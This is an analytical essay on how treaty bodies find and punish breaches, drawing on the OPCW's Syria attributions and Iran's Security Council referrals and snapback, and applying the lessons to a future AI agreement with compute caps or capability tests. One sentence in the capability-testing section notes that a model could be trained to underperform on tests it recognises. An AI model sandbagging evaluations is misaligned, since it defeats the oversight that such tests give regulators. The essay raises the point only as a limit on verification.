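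An automatic trigger for inspections would remove the accuser's main worries, which are retaliation and exposing its sources. Its value would depend on the rate of false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system watches 1,000 data centres, ten of which are in breach, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the sites in breach and about 50 compliant ones, so roughly five in six inspections would be of compliant sites. The IAEA's current glossary gives 1 per cent as a typical false alarm rate for nuclear accounts. At that rate, the system would flag only about ten compliant sites.

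Some false alarms might be useful, because when inspections often find nothing wrong, being inspected is no longer an insult. But too many would exhaust the inspectors and give governments an excuse to ignore them.

A trigger for inspection also doesn't guarantee access. North Korea kept inspectors out in 1993, and Iran has not let them verify its highly enriched uranium since the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. But a treaty can make refusing access itself a breach, an option that Baker and colleagues raise for AI. The body that rules on breaches would then have a case to decide even if nobody could establish what the chips had been computing.

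## Ruling that a treaty was broken and naming who broke it

Inspectors' evidence has no legal effect until an authorized body rules that a state has broken its obligations. If somebody has used a weapon, there is often also the question of attribution, which means officially concluding who used it. The OPCW worked on both questions in Syria for more than a decade, and the case is the fullest example of how a treaty body rules against one of its own members.

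### Consensus, votes, experts and judges

A body that works by consensus adopts a ruling only if no member objects. Such a ruling is hard to dismiss later, because even the accused state's allies accepted it. But an accused state can usually find one ally to block the ruling. The OPCW's members must try for consensus before they vote. In November 2025, the Chinese diplomat Wang Daxue complained that they were increasingly calling votes by default, China Daily (2025) reported.

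Voting solves that problem, but the outcome then depends heavily on how the rules treat abstentions. In the OPCW's Conference, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members that vote for or against, so abstentions don't count. The Executive Council needs two thirds of its whole membership, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against. In October 2018 the Council voted 27 to 5 for a draft budget, with 8 abstentions, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. The budget failed by one vote, even though more than five in six of the states that voted for or against it were in favour. The 23 votes that the IAEA Board cast against Iran in September 2026 would also have fallen one short under that rule.

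Governments could instead let expert staff decide whether a state has broken a treaty. Experts can work from evidence without instructions from any government, but governments seldom let them make the final decision. Governments could also use judges, who hear both sides and publish their reasons. ICC judges have ruled on states as well as individuals, finding that some members broke their duty to arrest suspects.

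### Syria joins and declares too little

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes against the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with Washington that Syria would instead join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded on 14 September, and the treaty took effect for it a month later. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council both adopted terms for destroying the weapons.

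Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships carried the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

But the declaration was incomplete. From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists identified 26 gaps and contradictions in it and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 concerned large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. The OPCW's staff also had information about more than 100 locations connected with chemical weapons beyond the 26 that Syria had listed.

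### Investigators without the power to name a culprit

Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who used them. This restriction probably made the mission easier for Syria and Russia to accept. It also led to some strange reports. The mission could find that a chlorine cylinder fell from a helicopter but could not name the government's side as responsible, even though no other side in the war flew helicopters.

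In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Over the next two years the investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015, and that Islamic State had also used chemical weapons. On 26 October 2017 they reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

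Russia had vetoed an extension of their mandate two days earlier. The investigation ended after Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend it, on 16 and 17 November, which 11 and then 12 of the Security Council's 15 members had supported.

Russia could refuse to renew the body that produced the findings, so it never had to overturn them. An ally of the accused can end any fixed-term investigation in the same way if renewal requires its consent.

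### The 2018 vote and the dispute over its legality

Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW's own Conference, where nobody has a veto. Eleven governments requested a special session, and on 27 June 2018 the members approved a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. China, India, Iran, Russia and South Africa were among those voting against. The proposal won 77 per cent of the votes cast for or against, but if abstentions had counted, its share would have been 62 per cent and it would have failed.

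The decision, published as *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), told the OPCW's staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It went less far for other countries, allowing a state that is investigating a possible attack on its own territory to ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the culprits.

Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is part of that power. Iran argued that the Convention gives the OPCW's staff no right to assign responsibility. McLeish reports that opponents thought the change needed a formal treaty amendment, while supporters held that the Convention already covered it. They cited articles that let the Conference consider any matter within the Convention's scope and review compliance with it.

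The supporters' argument seems stronger. A treaty body can hardly review compliance with a ban on using a weapon if it may never ask who used the weapon, and naming a culprit coerces nobody. Russia's position was at least consistent with its vote in 2015, when the Security Council itself created the investigators, but that position would give each permanent member a veto over every attribution.

The losing side continued the dispute through the budget. In October, the budget received 27 votes in the Executive Council, too few to pass, so the Conference had to settle the matter in November. Reuters (2018) described this as the first vote on a budget that members usually passed by consensus. The budget passed by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. A proposal from China and Russia for a working group to review how the June decision would be carried out lost by 82 votes to 30. The new attribution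 team survived because the Conference could overrule the Council and because abstentions don't count in its votes.

### What the attribution team found

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It has published five reports, one of which covers three attacks on the same village.

| Attack | Whom the team held responsible | Chemical | Report | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
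| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force | Sarin twice, chlorine once | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force | Chlorine | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State | Sulphur mustard | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force | Chlorine | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

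The investigation of Kafr Zeita, which took 21 months from March 2024 to December 2025, shows how the team works. According to the final report, OPCW (2026), investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. Chemists examined the remains of a yellow gas cylinder, which the OPCW had stored since 2017, for chloride in the corrosion, traces of reactive chlorine in the paint and loss of zinc from the brass valve. They also used the results to test whether somebody could have staged the scene. The team used satellite images, videos and interviews, including some with people who had tracked aircraft from the ground, to trace the cylinder to a helicopter from Hama airbase and to the unit that controlled it.

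Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which UN commissions of inquiry also use. This is lower than the criminal court standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team can't compel anybody to testify or hand over documents, and it can't rule that Syria broke the Convention. It reports facts to the Executive Council, which decides whether there is a breach. The team also passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal trials.

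Separating fact-finding from the ruling protects the experts a little, because a government that dislikes the legal conclusion has to argue with other governments rather than with the experts. It also adds a stage at which a case can stall.

### From the first report to the suspension

The team's first report, on Ltamenah, led to a ruling within three months. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The decision needed 28 votes to pass. Council members reasoned that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all its sarin by 2014, so they could find the declaration false without anyone locating the missing stock.

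The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its first declaration, but Syria did none of these.

In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Again the majority would have fallen below two thirds if abstentions had counted. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member, according to Newsday. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either. It remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and circulate documents. Reuters (2026) calls the measure "largely symbolic", which is fair, because it came four years after the attacks on Ltamenah and Syria would probably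 have been outvoted anyway.

### The change of government and the restoration of rights

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. Syria was still the same state party under international law and had the same obligations, but the new authorities let the OPCW in, and its Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025. That October, the OPCW's Executive Council welcomed "unfettered access to sites and personnel" and contrasted it with "more than 11 years of obstruction" under Assad (*Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

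By May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 suspected locations, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Earlier air strikes on suspected sites had also made it harder to establish what was in them.

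Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures from 2020. In November 2025 the Conference bypassed this condition by letting the Executive Council restore the rights after "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). In late May 2026 the OPCW was still reporting that Syria had completed none of the three measures.

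Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026 to include facilities, materials and munitions that Assad's government had left out. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from 67 states. Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 questions about the declaration were still open. Abdulghany stresses that the decision neither certifies the declaration as complete nor clears anybody of responsibility for the attacks.

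In August, OPCW teams verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs found in May, the first such destruction in the country since 2014. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference this in November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). At the same meeting, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, but the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also reported the bombs' destruction, in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

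### Did the rulings produce compliance?

Syria gave up chemical weapons twice, in 2013–14 under threat of air strikes and in 2026 under a new government. In the ten years between, the OPCW and the UN named the culprits, set a deadline and suspended Syria's rights, but Assad's government handed over nothing important in response.

The dates of the attacks also suggest that naming the culprit did little to deter Assad. The joint investigators first blamed Syrian forces on 24 August 2016. The attack on Kafr Zeita came less than six weeks later. All six attacks that the OPCW's own team has attributed to the government took place after that first finding, as did the one on Khan Shaykhun.

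None of the six attacks took place after the June 2018 vote, so the prospect of a permanent attribution team may have had some effect. But the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites that April, a week after the attack on Douma, and this could also explain the timing. The team also chooses which incidents to investigate, so its list isn't a complete record of attacks.

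The new government had its own reasons to cooperate. Syrians who had lived under these attacks had little wish to keep the weapons, and President Ahmed al-Sharaa has been trying to rebuild relations with the West (Taha 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The government would probably have given up the weapons even if Syria had kept its vote.

The change of government seems to have produced Syria's compliance, but the rulings determined what Syria had to do to comply. The new authorities inherited 19 specific questions that Assad's government had left unresolved, a legal duty to answer them, and a suspension they could work to lift. Without the investigations of 2014 to 2024, the OPCW might have accepted Assad's declaration as complete, and its teams would have had much less reason to search for bombs in 2026.

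### When the accused is Russia

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The British government said the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Britain asked the OPCW for technical help. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples, and designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain had not asked the OPCW to identify who made or used it, and the OPCW had no power to do so at that time. British police and prosecutors did that work and charged Russian suspects.

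In its June 2018 decision, the Conference held "the Syrian Arab Republic" responsible for using sarin. On Salisbury, it condemned the attack, cited the OPCW's confirmation and noted that Britain had identified the agent as a Novichok, but did not mention Russia.

In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and had used riot control agents as a method of warfare. Russia denies this. The OPCW examined samples from the front line at Ukraine's request and confirmed, in reports from November 2024 onwards, that they contained CS, a common tear gas.

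That result alone does not establish a breach, because the Convention bans CS only as a method of warfare, and police may lawfully use it against rioters. To find a breach, someone would have to establish who fired the grenades and why, which the OPCW's visits had no mandate to do. Wasil noted in November 2024 that the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged Russian violations.

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in an ordinary election in November 2023, six months before the American determination, and has failed to win it back each year since. Wasil also writes that Russia "lost its seat on the OPCW", which is imprecise, because Russia is still a member, votes in the Conference and has to accept inspections. The election defeats reflect what many governments think of Russia, but an election requires no evidence or finding of a violation, and the loser gets no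 list of things to put right.

Russia has no veto at the OPCW, so a veto cannot explain why there has been no ruling. The Conference created the attribution team against Russian opposition, and the same decision lets Ukraine ask for help in identifying those responsible. The obstacles are more practical. Investigators would be working close to an active front, Russia would be unlikely to let them question its soldiers, and the Security Council would probably not act on their finding. At least 28 members of the Executive Council would also have to vote openly against a nuclear power with which many of them trade. In 2020, only 29 members voted against Syria.

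This suggests that removing the veto from the ruling body is necessary for an AI agreement but may not be enough. The United States and China would each have more ways than Syria had to make other governments abstain, so a rule that counts abstentions as votes against would suit them both.

### A compute cap or a test of what the model can do

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if somebody intends it for a prohibited purpose, so its members have had to judge purpose from the start, as they would with AI models. Detecting the chemical is enough for sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, but not for chlorine, which water companies use every day, or for the tear gas CS. Purpose was easy to judge in Syria, because there is no peaceful reason to drop chlorine from a helicopter. Hard cases would be much more common with AI, since the same model can help to design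 a vaccine or a pathogen.

Treaty drafters can try to avoid such judgements by writing a bright-line rule, which depends on a number or a simple fact. The usual proposal is a compute cap, which forbids any training run above a set number of operations. Drafters can instead forbid the dangerous ability itself and test models for it.

Even with a compute cap, states could dispute whether a training run broke it. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trains a model for 30 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips never run at full speed. If they averaged 35 per cent of full speed, the run used 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations and was legal. If they averaged 45 per cent, it used 1.2 × 10²⁶ and was a breach. The accused state would argue for the lower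 figure.

Drafters could prevent this argument by capping the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed and the hours they ran, which is what inspectors can count most easily. This figure would overstate the operations actually performed, but ruling on a breach would then require only arithmetic. Drafters would also have to say whether several shorter runs on the same model count as one, because otherwise a developer could stay under the cap by splitting the work.

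The more serious weakness is that a compute cap goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that had once needed eight times as much. Members would have to keep lowering the cap, and treaty bodies change their lists slowly. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the Novichok agent used in Salisbury and its relatives to the Convention's list of most strictly controlled chemicals. The members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. At the rate assumed above, the compute needed would fall to about a third in those 20 months. Using Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout the delay because the Convention bans all use of toxic chemicals as weapons, but a compute cap alone has no such general ban behind it.

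A capability test comes closer to measuring the actual danger, but its result is harder to turn into a ruling. A treaty might forbid models that "substantially" help untrained people plan the production of a pathogen. Testers might then give the same planning task to 100 people with the model and 100 without it, and find that 40 succeed with the model and 25 without. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. Governments could cite the same experiment to argue that the help is trivial or that it is alarming.

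The result also depends on how hard the testers try. They may miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests that it recognises. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but completing a forbidden task during a test shows that the model has that ability.

Wasil discusses a proposal by Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, that combines both difficulties. States would build the most advanced AI in one joint, highly secure laboratory, and research on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would be illegal anywhere else. It would be clear whether a laboratory was the joint one, but somebody would still have to decide whether a company's project was research on general intelligence or just a better coding tool.

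The two kinds of rule would suit different judges. An expert secretariat could rule on whether a state had exceeded a compute cap, much as an auditor checks accounts. Governments could keep the right to overturn its findings, but only unanimously. The World Trade Organization works this way: its members adopt a trade panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A government that abstained would therefore help the finding stand. Neither the United States nor China could block a ruling alone, and either might refuse to sign for that reason.

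A finding about capabilities needs more protection against accusations of bias. Before anyone tests a particular model, states could agree on the tasks, the effort testers must put in and the score that counts as a breach. A panel of specialists from several countries would run the tests and report the facts, as the OPCW's attribution team does. Judges or a voting council would then decide whether those facts amount to a breach. Judges would be less open to pressure from governments than a council would, but they would depend heavily on the specialists.

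A treaty could also use the compute cap to decide which models need testing. Developers would have to submit every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and failing to submit one would itself be a breach. The OPCW did something similar in July 2020, when its members gave Syria 90 days to complete three tasks rather than argue about the size of its hidden stock. When the deadline passed, the staff did not need to make any judgement about sarin to report that Syria had completed none of the tasks.

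## Getting penalties imposed through the UN Security Council

The OPCW took away Syria's vote, and Assad's government handed over nothing to get it back. Only the UN Security Council can impose a penalty that every country has to apply. Iran is the longest test of that route. The IAEA's Board referred it to the Council in February 2006 and again in September 2026. The first referral led to sanctions within 11 months. The second had led to no new penalty by late November 2026, although Iran by then had near-weapons-grade uranium that inspectors could not account for.

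### The route from a finding to a penalty

A finding of non-compliance has to get through six stages before it costs the violator much.

| Stage | Who decides | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The treaty body's governing board | Too few votes on the board |
| Agenda | The Security Council, by nine votes, with no veto | Seven members that vote no or abstain |
| Negotiation of a text | Mainly the five permanent members | A permanent member that insists on weaker terms |
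| Resolution | The Security Council, by nine votes | One veto, or seven members that vote no or abstain |
| Sanctions committee and experts | All 15 Council members, by consensus | An objection from any member |
| National implementation | Each UN member | A government that doesn't change its laws or doesn't apply them |

Votes on the Council's agenda are procedural, so the veto does not apply to them. Russia asked for votes in March, June and July 2026 to keep Iran's nuclear programme off the agenda. It lost each by 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to *Iran* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work.

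A permanent member can trade its vote for weaker terms during the negotiation. Russia was building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr in 2006, and the Council's first sanctions on Iran exempted equipment for reactors of that type.

A resolution binds governments, but the UN has no customs officers or bank inspectors, so each government has to write the sanctions into its own law, tell banks whose accounts to freeze and search suspicious cargo. The Council usually sets up a committee of all its members to keep the list of sanctioned names and grant exemptions. It usually also appoints a panel of outside experts to trace illegal shipments. The committee works by consensus, so a Council member that failed to stop the resolution can still block the committee's decisions.

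### The Iran case from 2002 to 2018

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | An exile group reveals secret nuclear sites | – |
| 24 September 2005 | The IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 3 years 1 month |
| 4 February 2006 | The Board refers Iran to the Security Council | 4 months |
| 31 July 2006 | The Council orders Iran to stop enriching uranium | 6 months |
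| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 5 months |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers conclude a nuclear deal | 8 years 7 months |
| 8 May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | 2 years 10 months |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board again finds Iran in non-compliance | 7 years 1 month |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran's nuclear sites | 1 day |
| 28 August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany trigger snapback | 11 weeks |
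| 27 September 2025 | UN sanctions return | 30 days |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel start a second war | 5 months |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board refers Iran to the Council again | 6 months |
| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto the sanctions experts | 8 days |
| 19 November 2026 | The Board meets with inspectors still shut out of the bombed sites | 9 weeks |

The first sanctions came four years and four months after the disclosure, and most of that time passed before the case reached the Council. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, and the Board held off while their talks continued. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, and the Board ruled against it the next month by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The Board waited four more months before referring the case to the Council, which gave Western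 diplomats time to win over Russia and China. Both had abstained on the ruling, but they voted for the referral and for every round of sanctions that followed.

Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the IAEA, then imposed sanctions when Iran did not obey. By 2010, four rounds of sanctions had cut off nuclear and missile supplies, frozen the assets of listed people and firms, and restricted arms sales, banking and shipping.

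Iran nevertheless kept adding centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. It was enriching uranium with 164 of them in the spring of 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2015.

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 reversed much of this. The American ambassador told the Council that the deal would remove two thirds of Iran's centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium (UN, 2015). In return, the Council would lift its sanctions. The UN sanctions probably only partly explain the deal. American and European measures against Iran's oil sales and banks did far more economic damage from 2012, and Washington had also stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether.

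In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) notes that it eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal allowed 3.67 per cent and a weapon needs about 90. The threat of sanctions gives a government a reason to comply only if complying prevents the sanctions, and in 2018 the United States restored them while Iran was complying.

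### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. It did so because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on 21 June. Israel can hardly have planned the attack overnight, so the finding probably did not cause it. But any government that faces a finding in future will know that military attacks followed this one.

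The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*). Iran now had a large stock of enriched uranium and almost no inspections. When the Europeans acted, their only tool for restoring UN sanctions was seven weeks from expiring.

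### How snapback turned the veto around

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal included snapback because they thought Iran might cheat after the sanctions were lifted and that Russia or China would then veto new ones.

A participant in the deal that believed Iran was in "significant non-performance" first took the complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it. If that failed, the participant notified the Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no other member put one forward within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted such a draft within the 30 days, all the old sanctions came back into force without a further vote.

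A sanctions resolution normally needs nine votes and no veto, so Russia alone can stop it. Under snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which needed the same nine votes and no veto. Britain, France or the United States could each have vetoed that resolution, and Russia could not use its veto to keep the relief in place. A single permanent member that took part in the deal could therefore restore the sanctions, and no other member could prevent it. Germany, which has no veto, could also trigger the process, but it would have needed a permanent member to veto the relief or at least seven members to decline to support it.

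Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Under this pressure, Iran agreed on inspection procedures with the IAEA in September, but the agreement contained no deadlines, and the Europeans judged that they could not check its results in time. On 19 September, the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. It needed nine, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay got the same four votes a week later, according to Security Council Report.

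The sanctions returned 30 days after the notification. In 2006, the Council took 322 days after the referral to impose the first sanctions, with Russia and China cooperating.

Russia, China and Iran say that the procedure was invalid. The Secretary-General's report, UN (2025), summarises letters in which they argue that the Europeans lost the right to invoke it by breaking their own promises under the deal, and that the deal's complaint process was never completed. The Europeans reply that they activated that process in January 2020. The resolution's wording seems to favour the Europeans, because the right to invoke the procedure depended only on what a participant believed, not on whether it had kept its own promises. Iran's political complaint is stronger, because it accepted limits in exchange for trade and got little of that trade after 2018.

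The United States had tried to trigger snapback itself in August 2020. Most of the Council ignored the attempt because the country had left the deal two years earlier. A state that leaves an agreement may also lose its means of enforcing it.

### Restored sanctions with nobody to run them

Russia and China regard the restored sanctions as void and do not apply them. They hold that the whole 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry permanently removed Iran's nuclear programme from the Council's agenda. The European Union wrote the sanctions back into its own law within two days of their return. In September 2026, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour of renewing the panel of experts, which implies that they consider the sanctions binding.

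Nobody has a reliable count of how many other countries apply the sanctions, because the experts who were supposed to find out were never appointed. Choosing them required consensus, and their panel had no members throughout its first year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In April 2026 Russia and China rejected the candidates that the UN's staff proposed and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list (Security Council Report, 2026, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*). On 17 September they vetoed the panel's renewal.

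The American delegation accused Russia and China of trying to suppress evidence of their own dealings with Iran. It said it would stop pursuing the panel and instead seek a committee chair and new listings, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports the US allegations that Russia repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. If true, both would breach the restored sanctions. An expert panel could have examined the allegations, but without one, other governments have to decide whether they trust Washington.

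The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out that the committee has no end date, whereas the panel needed periodic renewal. This is why the committee survives. In 2017 Russia used the need for renewal to end the joint investigation in Syria, and in 2024 it did the same to the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

Snapback also had harmful effects beyond the Iranian case. By August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on chairs for any of its committees, the longest such delay in its history (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for snapback with China's implicit support. The snapback procedure drafted in 2015 prevented a veto of the decision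 to restore sanctions, but not of any later decision about running them.

### Inspectors shut out

Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which fits the warning by the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, that it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by the Board meeting of November 2026 they had not been able to do so for 17 months.

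Inspectors kept some access to undamaged sites until the second war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli attacks that day killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran struck back across the region. An interim agreement in June promised 60 days of talks on the nuclear programme, but three weeks later President Trump declared the ceasefire over. Since February inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September.

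IAEA inspectors were also due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the June 2025 strikes began, but had to cancel. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information about the uranium and immediate access to it. The Arms Control Association counts this resolution as another finding of non-compliance. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, 15 months after its June 2025 finding. The Council met on 27 October to hear Grossi's appeal for access, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because of the two vetoes.

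Iran argues that inspections cannot proceed under threat of attack. In a November letter to the IAEA, it cited public threats by the American president to strike its nuclear facilities again. It also expressed concern about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep such information confidential. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, had already told the Board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". In November he added that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster.

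The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran is "stonewalling". They told the Board that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle keeps them out. The IAEA takes a position between the two. It calls the situation after the attacks unprecedented and has proposed that access resume gradually, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. But it says that without cooperation, it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material.

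Iran's concern about confidentiality is reasonable, because inspectors need to know where the enriched uranium is, and that is also what an attacker would most like to learn. The concern is weaker as a legal defence, because Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends it in wartime, and the finding of 12 June 2025 concerned conduct from before the bombing began. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2026 that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is withholding access partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

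### Whether sanctions work

General studies have found that sanctions usually fail. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) judged about a third of the episodes it studied to be at least partly successful. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of that survey and accepted only five, arguing that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. *Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, 2016) looked only at UN sanctions aimed at particular people, firms or goods. It found that they changed the target's behaviour in roughly one episode in ten and limited what the target could do in a little over a quarter.

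Such figures cover only governments that went ahead and were punished. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that this hides most of the effect of sanctions. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons programme, and those with the most to lose never start. The governments that do go ahead have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them.

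Suppose 20 governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Sixteen depend heavily on foreign trade and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other four go ahead, and sanctions make one of them stop. A researcher who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of one in four, although sanctions or the expectation of them had stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

Miller tested the argument using data for countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The United States began to punish nuclear weapons programmes regularly in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws that made the threat of punishment credible. Miller found that, from then on, states dependent on the United States became less likely to start a programme, but sanctions still failed to stop programmes already under way.

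This is the best case for sanctions, but it has two limits. Countries that depend on the United States are often also under its military protection, so they have less need of a bomb, and statistics can only roughly separate the effect of dependence from the effect of protection. The threat Miller studied also came from the United States, which can impose its own sanctions without anyone's permission. We can learn little from it about threats from the Security Council, where a government allied with a permanent member can expect a veto.

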